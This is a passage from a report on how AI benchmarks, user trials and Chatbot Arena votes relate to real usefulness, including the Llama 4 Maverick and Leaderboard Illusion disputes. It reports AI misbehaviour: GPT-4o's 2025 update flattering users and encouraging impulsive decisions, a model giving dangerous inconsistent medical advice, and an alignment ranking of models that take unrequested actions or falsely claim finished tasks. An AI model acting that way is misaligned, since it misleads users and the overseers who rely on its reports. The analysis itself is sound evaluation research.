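One reason for such mismatches is that an overall index can hide differences between skills. Lee gives separate scores by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch's tasks included building data tools, but none of the five areas was mathematics, so GPT-6 Astra had little chance to use its greatest strength.

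With so few tasks, chance may also affect the results. Suppose the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. Over 11 tasks, the average difference has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Chance would be fairly unlikely to produce a 17-point lead but could easily produce a five-point one.

In the November test's research tasks, the models repeatedly reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about using models to grade such tasks. But two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether a model's work is good enough depends partly on the employer's standards.

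Epoch's tests isolate that standard of acceptance. Most benchmarks give a model credit for every item it gets right, whereas an employer needs the whole piece of work to be good enough to use. Epoch's tests are less useful for measuring how much work models can already do. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and it now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always make models look unready.

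### Comparisons with professionals' work

Experts can also compare a model's work with a professional's. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation saw a model's work beside a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

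Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons, while GPT-5 won or tied 38.8%. According to the experts, Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, including formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy but often lost because of poor formatting. A benchmark that checked only calculations and facts might well have ranked GPT-5 higher.

Whether the experts gave appearance too much weight depends on the work. Layout is part of the job in a sales presentation, but a well-formatted spreadsheet with a wrong total could do real damage. Experts are better placed than ordinary users to notice such errors, but they judged the work by inspecting it rather than by using it. Two experts who graded the same comparison agreed only about 71% of the time.

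Models soon improved on this test. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons. This score is relative, so it does not show how much of the model's work an employer could use without changes. The model can win with unacceptable work if the competing work is also seriously flawed, and it can lose with usable work if both are excellent.

The Remote Labor Index makes a similar comparison on paid freelance projects, including architecture, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's and good enough for a paying client to accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result when the benchmark was released was 2.5%.

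That release was in October 2025, about a month after OpenAI published GDPval's first results. The best models of the time therefore matched or beat professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks but almost none of the freelance projects. The freelance projects included many kinds of files and media that models handled badly, while GDPval's tasks were mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A claim that AI has reached a professional standard is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks were tested.

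Scores on the freelance projects have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better supporting software accounted for some of the gain. In Anthropic's November comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

These last three models rank in the same order on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 and the other two scored 169. This is some evidence that benchmarks can rank models by the quality of their professional work, even if they are a poor guide to how much of that work a client would accept. A five-point lead on the index corresponded to nearly twice as many acceptable projects.

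### When patients ask the questions

All these studies evaluate work that a model has done alone. But many people use a chatbot to help them make their own decisions, and the outcome then depends on both the person and the model. A controlled trial can isolate the effect of this interaction by comparing how well the model does alone with how well people do when they use it.

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,298 people in Britain (*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, 2025). Doctors wrote ten scenarios describing someone with symptoms, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally turn to, such as a search engine.

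When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the three models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, which had no assigned model and scored about 47%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

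Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In the transcripts of their conversations with participants, they mentioned one only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time, often because participants had left out important symptoms. Many participants then omitted the condition from their final answer even though the model had mentioned it, and participants reported a relevant condition in only about 34% of cases.

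Some of the models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other. A patient would have been unlikely to notice that the second answer was wrong.

Neither standard medical questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly people would do. A medical exam question contains the relevant facts and usually lists possible answers. In real use, the patient has to decide which facts to mention, and the model has to identify what is missing. More medical knowledge might therefore not make a model much more helpful unless its questions to patients also improved and its main advice became clearer.

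The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models are also old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial is strong evidence that exam scores were a poor guide to these models' usefulness to patients, but it cannot show how large the gap between the two is today.

### Turning a benchmark into a conversation

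The medical scenarios differed from ordinary benchmark questions, so the change of task could explain some of the gap between exam scores and patients' results. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) avoids this problem by using the same 396 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU to compare the accuracy of models alone, people alone, and people who could chat with a model. The models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

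A model's accuracy when tested alone did not reliably predict the accuracy of people using it. The two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. GPT-4o's large lead over Llama 3.1 8B narrowed considerably when people used the models.

One plausible reason for this is that people catch some of a weak model's mistakes, so they help it more than they help a strong one. They may also paraphrase a question badly, or stick to a wrong answer after a strong model has given the right one. The difference between two models' benchmark scores may therefore overstate the difference a buyer's users will notice.

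User trials are more useful when they include people who work without the model. Suppose people answer 60% of questions correctly alone and 75% with a model that scores 85% by itself. The model has helped them considerably, even though they would have done better to copy its answers. If they had scored 80% alone, using the model would have lowered their score. The model's benchmark score is 85% in both cases, so that score alone can't show whether the model helps its users.

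The researchers also trained a language model on some of the recorded conversations to imitate users. This improved the correlation between its predictions and people's accuracy on new questions by more than 20 points. Simulated users may therefore become a cheaper substitute for some trials, but the medical study shows that it is dangerous to rely on them without checking them against real people.

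Asking a chatbot multiple-choice questions is unnatural, and participants had no personal interest in the answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how interaction changes accuracy than of whether people were satisfied with the help they got.

### Developers who felt faster

Even experienced users can misjudge how much a model is helping them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR studied 16 developers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

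The developers also forecast how long each task would take without AI, which let the researchers allow for differences in difficulty. In essence, they fitted the formula

log *T* = *a* + *bA* + *c* log *F* + *e*,

where *T* is the time the task took, *F* is the forecast and *e* is the remaining variation. *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^*b*. Random assignment means that the developers could not choose AI only for the tasks it suited.

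Tasks took the developers 19% longer on average when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had reduced it by 20%.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 39% longer, but even the lower end is a slowdown, contrary to the developers' impressions. Specialists in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings. The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and spent time writing prompts, waiting for output, and checking and correcting code. They may have overlooked this time because it was spent in short stretches.

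METR notes that the best models of the time could complete 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which was partly why the slowdown was surprising. The slowdown is slightly less surprising given the later finding that maintainers would reject many passing patches. A developer has to find and fix the faults the benchmark's tests miss, and someone who knows a project well may write the code faster from scratch.

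The result also shows why people's own reports don't fully measure whether a model serves them well. The developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, and an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have revealed the error. They could still have had good reason to like the tools. Working with AI may have been less tiring or more enjoyable, and a developer could reasonably accept a slower pace in return. But someone who chose AI only to save time would probably have changed their mind on seeing the figures.

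A follow-up suggests AI has become more helpful since then, though it could not establish by how much. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Developers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so both intervals are consistent with no change in speed.

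These estimates probably understate the benefit, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time needed for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer submits only the tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will measure a saving of zero. Some people also declined to take part because they didn't want to give up AI, so the trial may have missed many of those who benefit most. METR concluded that it needed a different design to measure the effect.

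## Public preference votes as a measure

User trials are slow and small. Arena collects evidence much faster because a visitor only has to read two answers and pick one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in April 2023, and its ranking became the best-known measure of which chatbots people prefer.

Public preference votes mostly record immediate preference. They can show that people dislike a model that does well on benchmarks, but a model can also score too high if its answers please readers at first and are less helpful later.

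### From a prompt to a ranking

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for collecting public preference votes. A visitor types any request, and the site shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. The site also filters out conversations that name a model or company, so that reputation has less influence on the result.

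Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, using a scale borrowed from chess. If *A* and *B* are two models' scores, then

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*A* − *B*)/400)).

This is the formula from the beginning of the report in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 points. For a lead of 100 points, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, so the expected win rate is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and 400 gives 91%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every score would not change the predictions.

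To find the scores, a computer searches for the values that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

Σ log P(winner preferred to loser)

over all the votes. Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, B wins 64 of 100 against C, and A never meets C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, and therefore predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C. Arena can rank hundreds of models this way without testing every pair. But the prediction may be wrong if A beat B mostly on programming requests and C happens to be better than A at jokes.

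In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, Arena more often samples the pairs of models whose results are most uncertain, then weights the votes to correct for the uneven sampling. Each score has a margin of error, which gives a range, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own. With margins of five points either way, models scoring 1511 and 1503 would not count as different, because their ranges overlap.

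Differences in rank can look much more important than they are. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in late November with 1527 points and Kimi K3 22nd with 1488. A 39-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 56%, so voters would still prefer Kimi K3 44% of the time.

### What votes add to fixed tests

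Arena's users write their own requests, so the votes cover many uses that benchmark designers have neglected. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes in more than 100 languages. Chiang and colleagues sorted the requests into 600 topics, including poetry, programming and medical questions, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of requests. Because there is no answer key, a model cannot score well by repeating memorized answers from one.

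The votes also agree fairly well with more careful judgments. Chiang and colleagues gave graduate students at Berkeley samples of 160 comparisons from Arena. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and they spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%.

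The two students, who judged carefully, preferred the stronger model more often than users did. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles, while the students preferred it in 89% and 87%. Users preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76% of battles, while the students preferred it in 83% and 89%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The users' mistakes did not change which model won, because GPT-4 Turbo was far ahead in both match-ups, but such mistakes could change the result between closely matched models.

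Votes can also show that a large benchmark gain has made little difference to people's choices. Claude Fable 5.2 made gains on benchmarks and freelance projects, but it entered Arena's ranking in November 2026 in seventh place with 1503 points, level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. Many requests on Arena may be too easy for the newer model's extra ability to matter. In other cases it may matter, but voters who do not test the code or check the reasoning would miss it.

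Arena scores models only relative to each other, so its scores cannot show whether people find the answers good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed over that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. The trend remained after controlling for prompt type and difficulty.

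Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. People's standards had risen without changing which answer they preferred. The study therefore supports Arena's use of comparisons, but it also shows that comparisons don't measure whether either answer is good enough. By August 2024, the average model on the site would have been expected to beat the average model of May 2023 about 78% of the time, yet visitors still rejected both answers in about a fifth of battles.

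Arena's users and requests are also unusual. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. One published set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The average conversation on Arena lasted 1.3 turns, so few votes reflect how well a model handles a long task. A limit of 12,000 characters per prompt ruled out many long documents.

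### Length, formatting and tone

Arena's own researchers have found that presentation affects votes. In August 2024, they tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many people expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. In natural units, the adjusted model is

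P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *γz*)),

where *a* and *b* are the models' strengths, *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *γ* is the effect of that difference on votes. The full version has a *z* and a *γ* for each feature. For length, the researchers used

*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

then standardised it. Dividing by the total makes a gap of 20 words count for more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 40 and 20 words give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 give only 0.02.

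The method estimates each model's strength and the effects of style together. If a model wins mainly when its answer is longer, the method attributes much of its success to length and lowers its estimated strength. The adjusted score estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length had by far the largest effect.

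*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the controls for length and formatting. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the largest formatting coefficient, 0.029 for headings. If the two models are otherwise equal, an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure has odds of winning of e^0.238, or 1.27 to 1. That is a 56% chance, equivalent to a lead of 41 points. An effect of the same size in late 2026 would have been larger than the gap between the models in first and 22nd place.

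Voters also tended to prefer friendly answers, with very positive ones beating neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them and enjoyed the result. Emoji made almost no difference to which answer won.

The 64% figure overstates the effect of tone alone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. The coefficient for a very positive tone fell from 0.042 to 0.029 when the researchers controlled for length and formatting, so those features accounted for some of the apparent benefit of enthusiasm.

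Adjusting for length cannot separate padding from useful detail. If a question needs ten steps and one model explains all ten, its answer will be longer because it is better, and the adjustment may unfairly reduce its score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials. An experimenter could, for example, show some voters a full answer and others a shorter version with the same facts. The adjustment also covers only the features that someone has thought to measure, so a developer could still gain votes through unmeasured ones, such as flattery or jokes.

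### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, the announcement featured an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, which placed it second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model on Arena differed from the one people could download. Meta called the Arena version an "experimental chat version" in its announcement, and noted elsewhere on its website that it had optimised that version for conversation. Many readers missed these descriptions or did not realise how much the difference mattered. Users who tried the public version found its answers unlike the long, chatty ones on Arena.

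Arena responded within days. It said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version to the ranking, and changed its rules to require fair and reproducible evaluations. The public version later ranked about 32nd.

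Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said this was "simply not true" and blamed reports of uneven quality on the time outside services needed to set up the models properly. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account supports the complaint about switching versions but does not establish that Meta trained on test questions, and the Arena result did not depend on such training.

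The two Mavericks shared a name and a model family, but a change in final training was apparently enough to move one of them about 30 places. The change probably added little knowledge or reasoning ability. The experimental version fell in the ranking when Arena's researchers adjusted for style and tone, which suggests that presentation accounted for part of its success. Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, gives an extreme example of the model's style. When asked what time it was, the model produced bold text, emoji and several lists of options without answering.

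Even so, the votes for the experimental version were genuine, since voters preferred it to most of its rivals without knowing its name. The ranking misled buyers because they could not get that version, and because success in short comparisons may be a poor guide to how useful a model is in daily work. Likewise, the public version's 32nd place does not show that it was the 32nd most useful model.

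### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

A larger dispute began three weeks later, when Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They combined several sources of Arena data covering two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which develops competing models and had submitted some of them to Arena. The paper discloses this, and the other authors came from universities and a non-profit institute. In a published reply, Arena disputed several of the findings and accepted some of the recommendations.

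The most serious charge was that developers could privately test unreleased models under invented names and publish only the result they liked. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main Arena. All 27 of Meta's appeared in the month before the release of Llama 4. Meta had 43 when counting Arena's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option.

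Arena denied giving anyone special treatment. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had tested none before then, and its four private entries on the main Arena were part of their experiment. Both accounts could be accurate, because a published rule may still mostly benefit companies that have noticed it and have dozens of variants to test.

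Developers also had unequal access to data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena can see every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles. The highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

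Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also objected to Singh and colleagues' claim that open models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share at 40.9%. The figures differ largely because the lower one counts only fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the finished weights. Adding open-weight models raises Singh and colleagues' estimate to nearly 39%.

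The prompts would be useful to a developer partly because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Some are well-known puzzles, such as how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry". Arena is still much harder to memorise than a benchmark with fixed questions, but a developer with one month's prompts would have a good idea of what users will ask the next month.

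To estimate the value of this data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each copy received the same amount of training, but with a different share of data from Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
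|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. Arena replied that the experiment could not show how much a model would gain on Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed test graded by a language model, not by human votes.

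Arena's objection is fair. ArenaHard scores correlated 98.6% with Arena's ranking before the experiment, but the correlation may weaken once a developer trains on data that resembles the test. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of overfitting, because a model can become much better at answering ordinary requests without scoring higher on such tests, as InstructGPT did. A better check would use new open-ended requests from people who do not visit Arena. If the gain disappeared there, it would be specific to Arena's users. If it remained, the data would have made the model more helpful, and the complaint would be that few developers could get the data.

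Singh and colleagues also criticised how Arena retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking if users' requests change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through, as the second kind became more common, changed the ranking. The removed model's old results no longer reflected what users were asking. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.

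### How much a developer gains by testing many variants

The two sides disagreed most sharply about how much private testing could raise a score. Part of the answer is statistical. Suppose a developer tests *N* variants that all have the same true score, *s*. Each measured score is *s* plus an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard error of *σ*. The developer publishes only the highest measured score.

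The chance that every error falls below *z* standard errors is Φ(*z*)^*N*, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a single error does. For 27 variants, this chance is one half when Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/27), or about 0.975, which makes *z* about 1.95. There is therefore an even chance that the published score will be at least 1.95 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher still:

E[published score] = *s* + *σ* ∫ *z N φ*(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*,

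where *φ* is the density of the normal distribution. With 27 variants, the integral is almost exactly 2. A developer with 27 equally good variants should expect the best of them to look two standard errors better than it is.

The standard error of a model's score shrinks as the number of votes grows. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's win rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about seven points on Arena's scale, so the score has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

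| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in standard errors | Average excess after 3,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

Arena reported a similar result from its own simulation, a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains, about 100 points for ten variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about the spread of the variants' scores. The formula above supports that objection, because a 100-point gain from ten variants would require the measured scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, roughly ten times what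 chance produces after 3,000 votes.

According to The Decoder, Singh and colleagues considered it unrealistic for Arena to assume that variants are equally good, because different versions of a model often differ in ability. They had also run a small test on Arena, in which two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise, but a developer who can pick the higher score still benefits from that noise.

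When variants differ in quality, most of the gain from selecting the best one can be real. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is 6.3 points. The best measured score will be about 42 points above the average, with about 38 points from a real difference and 4 from luck. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is one purpose of a benchmark. It also notes that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If a model's score is 13 points too high because of luck after 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes will reduce the excess to about 1.3 points, though the developer may already have announced the early score.

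The 38 points are a real improvement at winning votes on Arena, which may be different from being useful. If the variants differ mainly in length and friendliness, testing 27 of them will tend to select the longest and friendliest. If usefulness varied among the variants as much as their Arena scores did, and the two had a correlation of 0.3, the selected variant would be about 11 points more useful than the average one, not 38. Collecting more votes would not fix this problem, because it does not depend on luck. It is also closer to what went wrong with Maverick, whose experimental version seems to have been much better at winning votes.

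### Voting on an answer and working with one

Some critics argue that people vote for qualities that would irritate them at work. A visitor to Arena may have made up a question just to see what the models do with it, and a long answer with headings and a cheerful opening can make a good impression without taking much of their time. The extra length matters more to someone who depends on a chatbot all day. An extra 200 words take about 50 seconds to read, which adds up to more than half an hour over 40 answers a day.

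Several findings fit this argument. Length and friendliness help an answer win votes. The graduate students who checked facts judged the models differently from users who mostly did not. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang, Hu and colleagues rated two chatbots almost equally until they learned whether they had bought the right product. Programmers' choices in their own editors only partly matched Arena's coding votes.

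Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, users had preferred an answer that made up a quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge would have disagreed with about half of the votes if users had chosen between the two answers at random, so its result implies that the votes contained almost no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement in the Berkeley check. The difference may be partly because the Berkeley sample paired a strong model with much weaker ones, which made the better answer easier to spot. Surge also has a commercial reason to argue that unpaid voters are unreliable.

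There is also evidence on the other side. Professionals care about presentation too, and experts in the *GDPval* study marked GPT-5 down for poor formatting. Longer answers may contain something the reader needs. Arena voters also have to read two answers instead of one, so padding takes up some of their time too.

None of these studies had the same people vote on isolated answers and then work with the same models. An employer could run such a test fairly cheaply. Staff would first choose between unnamed models in short comparisons, then use each model for a week, in random order and still unnamed, and choose again. If the models with the longest and warmest answers lost support the second time, the critics would be right about those qualities. For now, the critics' argument is convincing about padding, which plainly becomes more of a burden with use, but less convincing as a reason to dismiss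 votes in general. Flattery may also lose its appeal with use, and training on users' ratings can encourage it.

### What Arena had changed by late 2026

Arena has adopted some practices its critics wanted. In 2025, it promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep the label until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release. The early September edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) shows margins of error and vote counts beside the scores. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus five, from 27,189 votes. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had just entered in eighth place, carried the label "preliminary". This means the score may change, but it does not indicate how many variants Google had tested.

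Singh and colleagues' most important recommendation was that Arena publish the score of every private variant and let no one withdraw a result. Arena has not adopted it in that form. It replied in 2025 that it had always published results only for publicly available models. A provisional label deals with luck, because new votes correct a lucky score. Publishing every score would also let buyers see how extensively a developer had searched for a version that voters liked.

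*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena has expanded beyond votes on chatbot answers to measure factual accuracy and how well AI agents carry out tasks such as programming and document analysis. Arena ranks agents using percentages instead of the chess-style scale. These measures can detect failures that a reader would miss in a quick comparison.

IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes an alignment ranking that Arena added in October 2026. The ranking covers three kinds of misbehaviour: taking actions the user did not request, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Users may well vote for an answer that falsely reports success, because they are pleased to hear that the job is done. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was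 sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Six weeks later, Google's models held the first three places in the general ranking. Different models may therefore do well on the two rankings, as one would hope if the alignment ranking measures something that votes do not.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June. The customers include AI developers, so Arena earns money from companies it ranks. There is no evidence here that payment buys a better position, and a reputation for favouritism would damage the business. The service does give customers detailed analysis of what Arena's users like and dislike. A developer could use this analysis to fix real faults in a model, or to make its answers longer and more cheerful, and either might raise the model's score.

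## Model releases that tested well and drew complaints

Developers can learn what people like from their own users as well as from sites like Arena. ChatGPT, for example, lets users rate answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on these ratings, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. GPT-5, released in August, and GPT-5.2, released in December, both beat their predecessors on standard tests but drew many complaints, though for different reasons.

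### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's review of the episode describes four kinds of pre-launch check. Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In hands-on testing, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they mostly concern malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In A/B tests, a small number of users try the new model, and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between paired answers and how much they use the model.

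Offline results for the April update generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the favourable results and a few testers' unease, and it launched the model because the trial users had responded well.

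OpenAI finished releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. It praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, concluded that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

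That conclusion fits the difference between immediate and considered preference, but OpenAI published no figures showing that the trial users later changed their minds. The people who objected over the weekend may have been other users who disliked the flattery from the start.

### How thumbs-up data can weaken a safeguard

In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to its training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

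An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 2 points above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If the clicks have weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the frank answer's overall lead is

2(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 2 − 5*w*.

When the clicks have a weight of 0.3, the frank answer scores half a point higher than the flattering one, so training makes frankness more likely. At a weight of 0.5, the frank answer scores half a point lower, so training makes flattery more likely. The primary signal still rates the frank answer higher, but the clicks now outweigh it.

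Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. If a frank answer leads by two points and each of two changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points, the answer stays ahead after either change alone but falls behind after both. OpenAI's early assessment of its update was similar. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

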